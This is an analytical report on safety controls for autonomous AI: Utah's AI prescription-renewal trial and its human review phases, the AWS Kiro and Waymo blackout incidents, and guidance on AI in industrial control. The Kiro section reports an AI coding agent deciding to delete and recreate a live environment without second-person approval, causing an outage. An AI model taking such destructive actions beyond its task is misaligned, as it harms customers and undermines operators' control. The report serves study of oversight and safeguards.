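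A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests before it approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI must hand over to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, detects conflicting information or suspects a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The AI must also hand over when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't define these thresholds or set a deadline for the doctor to respond. An outside assessor therefore couldn't test the handover the way a technician can test a machine guard that must stop a blade within one second.

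In phase one, doctors review the decisions for the first 250 patients before any renewal goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, they review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the renewals are sent, and in phase three they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* gives a quota of 250 decisions for each category of medication, but the signed agreement sets 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

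Liability is less clear. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and a pharmacy expert quoted in Drug Topics (2026) says Doctronic has accepted liability for itself and its doctors. One of those doctors will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone. Yet the company's public terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, told Marketplace that courts haven't yet settled who is responsible when such a system makes a mistake (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

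### What 250 reviews can show

If reviews of 250 patients found no wrong renewals, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals a year, the reviews couldn't rule out as many as 240 wrong renewals, though most might do no harm. If the next 1,000 patients also had no wrong renewals, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 wrong renewals a year.

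A quota of 250 for each drug class would be stricter, but the 1.2% limit would still apply to each class. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so doctors would review 2,250 cases. Under the actual quota, they review an average of just over one patient per drug. Five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, about seven of the first 250 would renew one of those five. Even if all seven decisions were correct, that wouldn't rule out an error rate of one in three for the class.

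The later sampling would also be slow to reveal a problem. At 20,000 renewals a year, a 5% monthly sample contains about 83 cases. If a software update raised the error rate to 1%, the system would make about 17 wrong renewals in the first month, and the sample would have a 43% chance of including none of them.

### The first five months

In the early results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, so the results don't amount to a run without failures. Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases, but that study covered urgent care, not renewals.

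A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. The second doctors approved about six of every nine renewals that the first had questioned. If the second doctors were as strict as the first and had reviewed everything, they would also have questioned some renewals that the first had approved, about six of every 100 renewals overall. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85% of renewals.

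Of 20,000 requests, the system would recommend 14,400 for renewal, and in about 430 of those, both doctors would have wanted more information than it had gathered. Those renewals aren't necessarily wrong, but once the system works alone, nobody will ask for the missing information before the patient gets the drug.

State officials told the medical board, in slides titled *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the doctors were judging information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the AI and both doctors could all agree on a wrong renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, says more broadly that agreement rates alone don't establish safety.

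About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When its system and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

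The reviewers work for Doctronic, so the state has since started an independent evaluation. Independence matters because the trial agreement includes a measure of how often doctors and the AI concur but no pass mark, so officials could move the trial to phase two at 91% or insist on 99%.

### How the trial has changed

On 20 April, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately. They had learned of it only after it started, and they argued that every renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the trial was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every decision. This argument justifies phase one but doesn't help to show that phase two would be safe.

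The state tightened the rules. In its May memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the slides for the board list one drug as removed. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Officials have formed a joint working group with the board.

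Utah has approved more trials. In April, it let Legion Health renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients who already have a psychiatrist, as PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes. In a trial that began in September, Nolla Health's system can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the system issues them and review those for the next 500 daily afterward. By the zero-failure rule, 100 patients without an error would support an upper limit of only 3% on the error rate. But the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, none of them taken by mouth, and it doesn't treat severe acne, so its possible mistakes are easier to list than those of a system that handles 192 drugs.

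### Five faults under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A manufacturer decides in advance what risk is acceptable, works out how each hazard could hurt someone, adds controls and then judges the risk that remains. Designs that remove the hazard take priority, followed by protective measures and then warnings. Taking flecainide off the list removes a hazard by design, while questions about bleeding are a protective measure.

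The table applies this method to five faults that could affect a renewal.

| Fault | Possible harm | Means of detection | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale medication list: a hospital stopped a blood thinner, but pharmacy records still show it as current | Severe bleeding | Ask about hospital visits and check the hospital's record | Hold the renewal while a doctor contacts the hospital the same day |
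| Missing laboratory result: a patient on the diabetes drug metformin has no recent kidney test | The drug accumulates and can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | A program requires a result with a recent date and treats a blank as a fault | Order the test and let a doctor decide on a short supply |
| Corrupted allergy record: a data transfer drops the note that lisinopril made a patient's throat swell | A blocked airway | Compare two records, ask the patient and treat an empty field as "unknown" | Block the drug and have a doctor choose another |
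| Pharmacy-system outage | Missed doses, or a double supply if the system sends the order again | No confirmation arrives in time | Resend only under the same order number, and phone the pharmacy |
| Patient's wrong answer: someone on the blood thinner apixaban takes ibuprofen but reports no other medicines | Internal bleeding | Ask about common painkillers by name and about signs of bleeding | Send the case to a doctor if answers conflict or suggest bleeding |

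ISO 14971 also encourages manufacturers to separate the chance that a dangerous situation arises from the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose a hospital has stopped the drug for one in 200 patients who request a renewal, and the system's questions catch 80% of these cases. One request in 1,000 then leads to a renewal of a drug that the patient should no longer take. If one in 50 of those patients has a severe bleed, the overall probability is

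1/200 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

At 20,000 requests a year, that is one severe bleed every two and a half years. Nobody has measured these probabilities for Doctronic, but the calculation shows which ones a trial should estimate, and the rate at which doctors agree with the AI is not one of them.

An outage is the easiest of the five faults to detect. A program can also detect a missing result if its designers built in a check for one. But a stale list, a lost allergy and a wrong answer all look like ordinary information. A doctor who reviews only what the AI collected will probably miss them too, so the doctor and the AI are not independent safeguards against these faults.

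A second source of information would help more. The May memorandum lists what hospital and clinic records contain that pharmacy records may not, including laboratory results, allergies and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. The state office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share these records but not require it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and could lose access. It also argued that the list of eligible drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. That isn't quite right, since metformin is on the list and the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to it. The memorandum also proposes requiring blood tests for other drugs on the list.

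Holding a renewal is not always safe either. A patient can miss vitamin D for a week without harm, but someone who suddenly stops taking apixaban may have a stroke. For drugs like apixaban, the system needs a fallback that keeps the patient supplied. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of a current, non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. This would cover many outages of Doctronic's system, but not an outage at the patient's own pharmacy, because the pharmacy dispensing the emergency supply must have the prescription on file.

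### What IEC 62304 would require of the software

IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, puts software in Class A, B or C according to the worst harm it could contribute to, with Class C for death or serious injury. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail and may count only protections outside it. In phase one, Doctronic could argue that a doctor's approval is such a protection and justifies a lower class. That argument would fail in phase two, because the doctor might look at a wrong renewal only after the patient had taken the drug.

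For Class C, the manufacturer has to specify what the software must do, document its design down to individual units, test those units and link each hazard to the control that addresses it. It must also track versions and investigate reported problems. A conventional program that rejects old laboratory results can meet all these requirements, but a language model can't meet the design requirement in the same way because its weights don't divide into units with separate purposes.

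If the model comes from another company, it could count as "software of unknown provenance", meaning a component whose development records the manufacturer doesn't have. To use such software, the manufacturer must state what it needs the component to do, identify the exact version and review the supplier's list of known defects. A model supplier can provide a version number but has no complete list of the questions its model answers wrongly.

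Changes to the system make this harder, because the manufacturer must analyse each one for new hazards and repeat the tests it affects, and nobody can predict which of a language model's answers an update will alter. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that feed patients' outcomes into training. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor's significant changes to an accepted system get less scrutiny than the original system did.

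One such change is already under discussion. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them overcautious, and Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Out of 20,000 requests, the system refers 5,600 to doctors, of which about 1,740 didn't need a doctor and 3,860 did. If tuning led the system to approve half of the requests that didn't need a doctor but also 5% of those that did, about 870 patients would get their drugs sooner, and about 190 would get a renewal that a doctor should have seen. The agreement doesn't require a new review of 250 patients after such a change.

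Utah seems to have recognised part of the problem. *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, from the state office, asks applicants how they would return a trial to an earlier phase if performance worsened. IEC 62304 would require a company to consider the risk before releasing the update. A sensible design would keep firm rules, such as the drug list and limits on how old test results can be, in conventional software and use the language model mainly for the conversation with the patient.

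### A medical device or the practice of medicine

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while states license the people who practise medicine. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, and wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Is AI the right prescription* (2026). An article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system meets the FDA's definition of a device.

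Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raises a separate question for the university's News Bureau: whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe drugs at all. She thinks a legal refill probably needs a human clinician. Utah can't settle either question, because a state can waive only its own rules. Its agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law and responsible for obtaining any federal permits.

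The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency had not authorised any generative AI model as a medical device when Penn LDI published its article. By contrast, the FDA reviews the evidence for insulin software before it goes on sale. Declining to intervene would not mean that the FDA had found the system safe or legal, and the agency could still change course.

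Both descriptions can be true. A doctor who orders an X-ray is practising medicine, and the X-ray machine is still a device. Doctronic's argument is strongest in phase one, when a licensed doctor makes the final decision. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the reasons for its advice and don't have to rely on it. Once the AI sends renewals straight to pharmacies, it is no longer advising a professional who can review its reasons.

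The classification affects fault tolerance because the FDA recognises both ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 as standards that device makers can use to support their applications. Utah's agreement mentions neither. Some doctors would prefer to license AI systems in roughly the way states license physicians. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). State officials are considering a model in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would then supervise a "digital residency". That could test clinical judgement, but a system that passes a medical examination can still send an order twice when a connection fails.

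### Doctors' mistakes, delays and automation bias

Supporters of the trial object that critics compare the AI with an ideal doctor. In ordinary practice, a clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of renewal requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. The May memorandum describes this pattern but states that precise national data are limited. It also notes that though emergency doctors and pharmacists often work without full records, they can at least see or talk to the patient. Past records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's system handles.

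Delays in renewing prescriptions also cause harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share of that 30% would be fewer than 400 deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these, because the obstacles include cost. Still, preventing a few dozen deaths could outweigh a small number of serious errors.

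Neither side has the figures to settle this. A fair test would give the same renewal requests to the AI and to doctors working at their normal pace. Some requests would contain planted faults, such as a stopped drug or a missing kidney test. Researchers could then compare how many faults the AI and the doctors missed and how long patients waited.

Critics also doubt that doctors will remain effective reviewers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that pressure to work quickly can lead doctors to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, and cites research on medical professionals' automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of its renewals and considered many of its handovers unnecessary, so they weren't approving everything. But the trial was small and under close public scrutiny. A doctor who reviews 100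 renewals a day, 99 of them correct, may become less careful.

The state could measure this by planting wrong renewals in the reviewers' queue, much as engineers inject faults into software. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 75%. A run of 250 apparently correct renewals would support an error rate below 1.6%, rather than below 1.2%. Public Citizen has proposed that companies document when doctors override the AI. Those records would be useful but wouldn't reveal the mistakes doctors accept.

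### Error reports and hospitals' own limits

After phase two, the state will depend much more on reports of harm. Doctronic must report any bad outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bleed may go to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic, and the doctors may not ask who renewed the drug.

A wider reporting network could help connect such cases. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its network to reports of AI errors and risks from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal a fault that no single hospital sees often enough to recognise, but they can't give a failure rate, because many errors go unreported and nobody knows how many decisions the AI systems made in total.

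Hospitals are also setting their own limits. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders from Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other organisations explain which uses of AI they still refuse. Others, including Intermountain and University of Utah Health, are willing to take part in Utah's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

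A hospital can enforce a refusal only if it knows which agents are running. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, 28% said their organisations had agents in regular use, and 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval. Imprivata has an interest in the result because it sells products that control access to hospital systems, but there is other evidence of the problem. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how an AI meeting assistant joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario through an old recurring invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

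Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommends giving an agent permission for one task and a limited time. An agent that renews prescriptions could then read a patient's drug list for ten minutes but couldn't change a doctor's order. The time limit would also have kept the meeting assistant out once its permission expired. Neither limit would stop a wrong renewal that the agent had permission to send.

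## A cloud agent and a robotaxi fleet that failed in service

In mid-December 2025, a tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working after engineers let an AI agent make changes to it. On 20 December, a power cut in San Francisco left taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, standing in traffic. Both companies have published accounts that conflict in places with what employees and city officials report.

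### What Kiro did

AWS launched Kiro, a coding agent that can also change running systems, in July 2025. Cost Explorer, which shows customers how much they are spending on AWS, later failed. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter, reports that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

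Amazon replied that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Computing, storage and databases kept working. An AWS spokesperson told Sherwood News that the region was one of two in mainland China. AWS also called the event brief in an email to Reuters, which The Standard quotes, but Amazon's public statement gives no duration.

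The accounts also differ on whether there was a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon said publicly that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. But it had told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the second incident disrupted only an internal system.

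### User error or AI error

Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It considers the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Employees told the Financial Times that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. In both incidents, the engineers also made their changes without the normally required approval from a second person. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

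In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the excessive permission was a dormant fault, and the agent activated it by deciding to delete a live system. Amazon is right that a person with the same permission could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer might not have chosen to delete the system. Amazon says it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. Suppose engineers cause ten outages in 100,000 changes and agents cause two in 5,000. The agents would have caused fewer outages but at four times the rate, and two outages are too few to show that the difference is real.

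Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an interest in blaming the settings. But if correct settings are the only thing stopping an agent from deleting a live system, they are a safeguard, and someone has to check them as carefully as a technician checks a machine guard.

### Four controls that would have applied

Companies that run large computer systems already have ways to limit the damage from a bad change, and the following four would have applied to Kiro.

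Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. Kiro would have had its own account instead of the engineer's permissions. That account might have let it read logs and adjust Cost Explorer's settings, but not delete the environment. An attempt to delete the environment would have produced a permission error. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, such errors usually stopped agents visibly.

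Under change control, someone describes a change in advance, including what could go wrong and how to undo it, and a second person approves it. After the incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems. That wording doesn't specify whether the reviewer approves only the access or each action as well. Because an agent chooses its own steps, a reviewer who approves only the access will not have seen a deletion the agent decides on later, so approval has to cover the dangerous step itself.

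Reviewing every change would take too long. If a department's agents make 400 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 67 hours a day, the full-time work of eight people. If only 2% of the changes can destroy data or stop a service, reviewing just those takes 80 minutes. Conventional software can sort the changes by type of command, so the agent doesn't have to judge which of its actions are dangerous.

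In a staged rollout, engineers try a change on a test copy, then on a small part of the live system, and continue only if it works. For Cost Explorer, they could have built the new environment beside the old one, moved 1% of customers to it first, and deleted the old one only after the new one had worked for everyone. AWS's division into regions limited the damage, since Cost Explorer kept running in the other 38.

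Rollback needs an earlier version to return to, and deleting an environment removes that version unless a complete copy exists elsewhere. Engineers also need to practise restoring the copy, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take days to load. If the interruption did last 13 hours, AWS either had no quick rollback for this case or couldn't make it work. A delay that long hardly matters for a spending report, but before a hospital lets an agent change the system that holds its medication records, it would have to decide how long its wards can manage without them and show that it can restore them within that time.

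These controls apply to what an agent does, but an agent can also cause an outage through what it tells people. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents until someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Limiting the agent's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer made the change. Checking the wiki page's date might have helped, just as it would with an old blood result.

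Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and US government agencies had outages in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no sign of a common cause or a cyberattack, so the outages are not evidence of agent failure.

### The power cut in San Francisco

The San Francisco power cut began with a fire at an electricity substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars follow the rule for human drivers and treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and that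 they had worked in smaller outages.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections and added to the congestion.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the same regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.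 The county's transport authority, SFCTA, mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account on behalf of the agency and the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two timelines.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark |
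| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
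| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both may be right, because the car at the substation could have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city has records of at least four such incidents.

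Reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, partly because it let passengers finish their trips, so some cars were still on the streets. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also admits that it can't always separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

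### How the human backup ran out

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time as backup for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars but don't drive them, and the driving software can reject their advice. This ratio is efficient as long as few cars need help at the same time.

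Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which requests help once every ten hours on average. That makes 100 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 300. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will usually stay within about 20 of 100, so the staff will almost never fall behind. An accountant may therefore think the team is three times larger than it needs to be.

Then a power cut makes each vehicle ask once an hour. There are now 1,000 requests an hour, and the staff fall behind by 700 an hour. The backlog grows more slowly as vehicles stop, because a waiting vehicle makes no new requests. If requests arrive at a steady rate, the number of vehicles waiting after t hours is about

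W = 700 × (1 − e⁻ᵗ)

After one hour, about 440 vehicles are waiting. The number eventually levels off at 700, or 70% of the fleet, because the 300 still moving make only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each request then waits for more than two hours, even though the staff work as fast as ever.

This is a common-cause failure of a human safeguard. The power cut created the same need for help across the whole fleet. Testing one car at thousands of dark signals, with staff answering promptly each time, would not have revealed the problem. The test would have to include the whole fleet and its support staff, for example by sending the staff a simulated surge of requests.

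The power cut overloaded a second human backup, Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the same surge in requests from its cars. If so, the city couldn't count the hotline as independent protection. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they called it five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

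A stopped car is normally in a safe state, or close to it. One car waiting at a dark intersection delays a few drivers, but if dozens stop on the same evening, an ambulance may not get through. A hazard analysis of a single vehicle can miss this danger because it depends on how many other cars stop. Cars can also block one another, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that the gridlock may be hard to clear if remote staff handle each car separately.

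### What Waymo changed

Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the illustration, a company that took 55 minutes to react, as Waymo did after requests rose at about 5 pm, would have about 420 vehicles waiting. If an alert led it to act after ten minutes, about 107 would be waiting. The company would still need a way to get its cars off the road, or the number would keep rising.

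Waymo can also now mark a region as having a blackout. At a city hearing in March, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Reducing requests this way is quicker than hiring more staff. In the illustration, the existing staff could keep up if the change removed at least 70% of requests, whereas without it the company would need more than three times as many people. But the cars lose a check that Waymo once thought necessary. The 7,000 crossings on 20 December are some evidence that they can manage without it, though remote staff may have helped with some of them.

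The company told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and now ranked problems by urgency. It would not say when it would have more capacity or how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who co-led the hearing, wanted a workforce that could expand in an emergency. He compared the wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

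Marking blackouts doesn't help when cars get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused traffic jams on streets flooded by a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A time limit would be a more general safeguard. A car that got no answer within, say, 30 seconds would clear the intersection and park by itself if it could do so safely. The company could also limit the number of cars on the road to what its staff can support in an emergency, which would be 300 in the illustration.

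San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test those plans. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by demanding proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the communications that remote help depends on.

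The state has asked for less than that. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked Waymo in May to describe its procedures for major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California. They checked whether its passenger safety plan covered the required subjects. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. Staff ruled this objection out of order, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe on public roads.

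At the hearing, Waymo also said that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that is true, the benefit is spread over millions of trips, and the cars can still fail all at once, as they did on an evening when the fire department had 58% more calls than usual.

### Approval that can wait and approval that can't

Kiro caused harm while the computers around it were working and it had access to them, so protection had to come from limits on what it could do. Waymo's cars responded cautiously to an external fault, but that response depended on people who could not answer in time.

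Kiro acted without a second person's approval, and the robotaxi fleet overloaded its human approval process. Requiring approval would have been a good safeguard for Kiro even if the reviewer had taken until the next day, because Cost Explorer could presumably have kept running in the meantime. A car in an intersection can't safely wait that long. Before relying on human approval, a designer should establish first what happens while the agent waits, and then how many agents could be waiting at once.

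A hospital could run into both problems with one agent. Suppose the agent prepares 60 drug orders an hour and refers one in ten to a pharmacist, who can check 15 an hour. If the laboratory link fails and the agent correctly treats every order as doubtful, it refers all 60, and the backlog of unchecked orders grows by 45 an hour. For urgent orders, the hospital needs a second pharmacist on call or a way to get blood results by telephone.

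## AI in industrial control and power grids

Companies that run substations, gas networks and waterworks are starting to use AI. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written with partner agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and it uses "safety" to mean functional safety.

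### The levels of an industrial network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from sensors at the bottom to office computers at the top. The table applies the model to a waterworks and includes the guidance's examples of AI uses at each level.

| Level | Equipment | At a waterworks | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | The chlorine sensor and the dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
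| 1 | Local controllers | The program that sets the chlorine dose | Small pretrained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screens on which operators watch the dosing | Models that warn of early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of readings from every process | Predictions of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
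| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, purchasing and staff planning | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from the plant. An agent's place in the network matters less than which systems it can reach. An agent on the business network that can change the chlorine dose is as dangerous as a faulty controller at level 1.

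CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. The waterworks might copy its readings to a separate server every minute. The agent reads the copy and recommends a lower dose, and an operator decides whether to enter the change. Neither the agent nor a hacker who takes it over can reach the dosing pump. If the copying stops, the last readings stay on the server and still look normal, so the agent has to check how old they are. The operator may also accept a wrong recommendation.

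### Language models and safety decisions

In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The models may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies give no failure rates to support this judgement, but it is consistent with the reading of TR 5469 that puts general-purpose agents in Class III, for which there is no known method of showing that the risk is low enough.

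The judgement doesn't rule out all AI, since one of the level 1 examples is a small model that helps maintain a safe state. Such a model has a fixed set of inputs and only a few possible outputs, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a language model.

It isn't always clear what counts as a safety decision. Closing a gas valve obviously does, but sorting alarms may too. If an agent ranks 200 alarms by urgency and puts an overheating transformer 150th, it has in effect decided that nobody will look at the transformer for a while. A utility could have conventional software put the alarms identified in its hazard analysis first and let the agent sort only the rest.

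The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval has limits too, as when the staff supporting Waymo's cars were overloaded.

### Returning to conventional control

CISA and ASD’s ACSC want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but they suggest no figures. Suppose an agent runs the pumps that keep a reservoir between 2 and 4 metres deep, and chooses the hours when electricity is cheapest. A conventional controller can do the same job at a higher cost. The utility might switch to it in any of these cases:

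- The level falls below 2.3 metres or rises above 3.7, which leaves time to correct it.
- The agent sends no command for 60 seconds.
- The agent's forecast of water demand is wrong by more than 15% for three hours in a row, which may mean that conditions have changed since its training.

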